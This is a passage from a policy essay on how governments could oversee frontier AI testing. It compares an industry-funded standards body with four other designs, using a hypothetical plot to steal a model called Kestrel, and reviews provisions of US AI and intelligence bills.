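Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a "Frontier AI Standards Body" on July 14, 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Nguyen and colleagues explain that AI companies would submit models to the new body up to 30 days before release, to be tested for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but companies would later have to do so to release a model in the United States. Three days after the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

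The main advantages of an industry-funded body are money and skill. AI companies employ many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, and a body they funded wouldn't be limited to civil service salaries. A private organisation can also discipline its own industry, as FINRA does by fining brokers and barring some from the business. But in 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that tried to keep a model off the market might likewise need a government department to confirm its decision.

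Nguyen and colleagues compare company funding to the fees credit-rating agencies took from the issuers of bonds they rated. The agencies lost public trust over those fees in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to avoid this problem by giving public members more board seats than industry members, but even public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. Nguyen and colleagues would fund the safety standards entirely from outside the industry and spend the companies' money on shared testing tools. They would also tie several years of funding to access, including access to models that companies use only internally, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

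Secret intelligence is harder to fit into this design. FINRA's examiners have never had to handle findings that were valuable to a foreign power. An AI body with early access to every leading company's models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

The body might well finish testing Kestrel within 30 days. But its staff couldn't read the report about the contractor unless the government had cleared them, and board members from competing companies shouldn't read it, because they would learn about a rival's security problem. The intelligence would probably go to the department that supervised the body. That department might then have to overrule the body's verdict on Kestrel without being able to tell it why.

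### The five designs compared

The table compares how the five designs would handle Kestrel. Most of the speeds are rough guesses, but the 105 days come from the CFIUS timetable and the 30 days from Hassabis's proposal.

| Design | Who learns of the plot | Who decides on the release | Speed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-run centre | The centre; the company if the centre chooses | The centre's director | One or two days | The agency puts its own operations first |
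| Civilian lead with a cleared group | The group and the body's cleared head | The civilian head | Two or three weeks | Suggestions turn into instructions, or nobody warns the company |
| Required assessment, no vote | Cleared decision-makers | The civilian body | About a week with new deadlines; up to 105 days at CFIUS's pace | The assessment comes too late, or nobody dares to disagree with it |
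| Commission with a military liaison | The commissioners and the liaison officers | The commission, or the president after an appeal | Days if they agree, months if they don't | Military needs take over the body's work |
| Industry-funded body | The supervising department | The body, subject to its supervisor | Up to 30 days | Companies influence the verdict, and the testers never see the intelligence |

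A government could combine several of these designs. A civilian body could use a cleared group to improve its tests and also receive a required assessment before any major decision. The FBI could deliver urgent warnings to companies under any of the designs, which would weaken speed as the best argument for an intelligence-run centre. If a separate rule got warnings to companies within two days, the government wouldn't need to put the testers inside the intelligence community to protect Kestrel.

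### Money, appointments and borrowed staff

A civilian body should have its own budget, because an agency that pays for the body's laboratory can also close it. A multiyear budget would be better, since testers need computing power and private networks that take more than a year to build. The body should also pay the agencies for any secure rooms or computers it uses, so that an agency would find it harder to present them as a favour it might withdraw after an unwelcome finding.

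Control over appointments has become harder to protect in the United States. Under the 1946 Act, the president could remove an atomic energy commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. After *Trump v. Slaughter* in the summer of 2026, a similar rule would probably do little to protect the members of an AI commission. Congress can still require the Senate to confirm the head of the body. That wouldn't prevent a sudden dismissal like Collin Burns's, but the administration would then need the Senate to confirm a successor.

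Staff on loan from an intelligence agency know which questions to ask it, but many of them will go back, which puts their independence at risk. UNMOVIC, the later inspection body in Iraq, used no borrowed inspectors but received little intelligence. An AI oversight body could accept some borrowed staff but cap them at a tenth of its technical staff, exclude them from deciding ratings, and have civilian managers review their performance. The cap should also apply to each team, because ten borrowed officials in a technical staff of 100 could otherwise make up the entire hacking team.

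These limits could slow a new body that urgently needs people with clearances. An exception would be reasonable if it had a fixed end date, but a permanent one would defeat the purpose of the limits.

### No spying with the test copy

A company that lends the government a model for testing should be able to trust that nobody will use it to attack a foreign network. The basic rule is that the agency may use the copy only for the test, must run it on a separate system, and must delete it by an agreed date. Logs would record who used the model and for what, and an inspector general could check them. If the model found a flaw in someone else's software, the testers would report it to the software's maker or to the government's vulnerability review board.

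Some of this would be hard to enforce. A tester who later joined a hacking unit couldn't forget a method Kestrel had used. The rule also wouldn't stop the NSA from buying the same model under an ordinary contract. But the company would then know what it was selling and could negotiate the terms, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon.

Military officials could fairly object that the ban might waste an important ability during a war. The law could allow an exception if the developer agreed in writing and the agency told the congressional intelligence committees. The civilian body should also know about the exception. Otherwise, like UNSCOM, it might be accused of spying it knew nothing about.

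### Written reasons and expiry dates

Officials will sometimes side with the security agencies against a civilian body, sometimes rightly. An official who overrules the body should sign a written explanation within a few days and send Congress a copy. The explanation could have a secret annex, but the official should at least disclose publicly which finding was rejected and under what authority.

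A signed order wouldn't necessarily have prevented the June 2026 pause in CAISI's reports, but everyone would have known who ordered it, which reports it covered and when it was due to end.

Officials can also influence a finding informally, for example by phoning the body and persuading it to soften its draft. The body should therefore keep its original verdict and a record of every outside comment that changed it. Otherwise, officials could avoid giving reasons by pressing for changes informally instead of formally overruling the body.

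The ordinary deadlines for declassifying American secrets are too long for AI. If an official can't name an earlier date or event, classification normally lasts ten years and can last up to 25, but a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. The public couldn't read the scientific advisers' report against the hydrogen bomb until the 1970s, more than 20 years after Truman decided to develop it.

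A better rule would release most test results 90 days after the developer fixed the problem, or a year after the test if the problem hadn't been fixed. An agency that wanted to keep them secret for longer would have to explain why. The release should be automatic, because a rule that only requires yearly review can let secrecy continue forever. The rule should cover what the model did but not the intelligence that prompted the test, because details that might identify an informant need much longer protection.

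### What the bills in Congress would do

The main American bills on frontier AI give civilians new powers but include little about where they would get intelligence. The 2027 intelligence authorisation bill offers intelligence to AI companies but does much less for civilian testers.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public text of the three main AI bills. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan among the bill's sponsors. The July version would put an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The under secretary would license private "independent verification organisations", and each of the largest developers would have to hire one. This resembles the industry-funded design, with the government deciding who is qualified to do the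 checking.

The summary, which covers all nine sections of the bill, gives no role to any intelligence agency. If a verifier found that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then restrict the model with a 45-day provisional order or a 90-day final order. Renewing a final order would require a new finding, and every order would have to state its basis. If the company asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order, and the company could also go to court.

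The bill would make this the only way the federal government could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the NSA director couldn't do so alone. But officials might still restrict a model on other grounds, such as export control, as Commerce did with Anthropic's models in June.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would do little for Kestrel until a model had been stolen. The bill's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes the theft of a model but not a plot to steal one. Verifiers would have the right to see a developer's unredacted records, but not a threat assessment. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so verifiers wouldn't have to consider dangers from the NSA's lawful use of a model.

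The bill does better on secrecy. Published versions of the verifiers' reports could leave out material to protect national security, but they would have to describe and justify the omissions. The attorney general, or a state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports, could challenge an omission as excessive. The under secretary would then have 30 days to review it.

The under secretary's position would be weak. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the office depends on a single line among the definitions. That line provides only for the commerce secretary to appoint the under secretary, without requiring Senate confirmation or setting a fixed term.

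Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. It also wouldn't override stronger state laws, while the July version would have blocked some of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Secret advice would matter more then because it could keep a model off the market, so the developer would have a stronger claim to know the reasons.

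The third bill is the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of it on November 19, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists civil penalties, due process and "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models. The sponsors say that unchecked AI threatens national security, among other things, but their statement doesn't mention intelligence agencies. According to Transformer, the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could act quickly on a warning about Kestrel's contractor if they had clearances and someone passed it on to them. An agency might try to fill some of these posts with its own people, which is a good reason for the bill to limit borrowed staff. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments,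 so they could add such a limit.

The intelligence bill is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee sent to the full Senate in May. Section 701 would create almost exactly the warning channel Kestrel's developer needs. In a three-year pilot, the NSA's AI Security Center would give companies intelligence about foreign attempts to steal, sabotage or misuse their models. The NSA couldn't use the programme to set standards for AI, and taking part wouldn't count as government approval of a company's products.

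This channel has two serious gaps. Only companies that supply an intelligence agency or the Defense Department would qualify, so one that had fallen out with both might get no warnings. A company would also need the NSA's permission to share what it learned with anyone except participating companies and intelligence agencies. CAISI is neither, so Kestrel's developer could know about the plot and be forbidden to tell the civilian testers.

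Other parts of the bill might help CAISI directly. One would place a counterintelligence office in the Commerce Department, and another would clarify that the director of national intelligence can share intelligence with other federal agencies, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Permission to share is much weaker than the duty to share that CFIUS relies on. The committee also suggests faster clearances or "one-time read-ins" for leading AI companies and researchers. A read-in lets someone hear a particular secret without completing the full clearance process, and it could work equally well for a CAISI biologist who needed a specific piece of intelligence about one group.

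Section 704 would have the NSA run a secure test-bed where private and academic researchers could examine unreleased models with the developers' consent. The NSA could restrict what they published only as needed to protect classified information or company secrets. CAISI and other federal agencies could use the test-bed too if they covered the cost. But the section doesn't stop the NSA from using what it learns there in its own hacking. Section 701 is stricter with companies, which could use the NSA's intelligence only to detect, prevent or limit malicious foreign activity.

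The bill would also ask the NSA's director to evaluate whether the government's process for handling software flaws identifies AI vulnerabilities well enough. The NSA has a stake in that process, so Congress would be wise to get a second opinion.

Section 709 comes closest to the CFIUS model. The director of national intelligence would have to assess the risks in writing at least 90 days before Commerce licensed the export of American model weights, advanced AI chips or chip-making equipment. The section lists the president and the congressional intelligence committees as recipients of the assessment, but not the commerce secretary, who would decide on the licence. The same 90-day rule would apply before the United States joined any agreement on AI with a foreign government. Read broadly, the rule could delay a new testing agreement between CAISI and Britain's AISI by three months, even if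 it were urgent.
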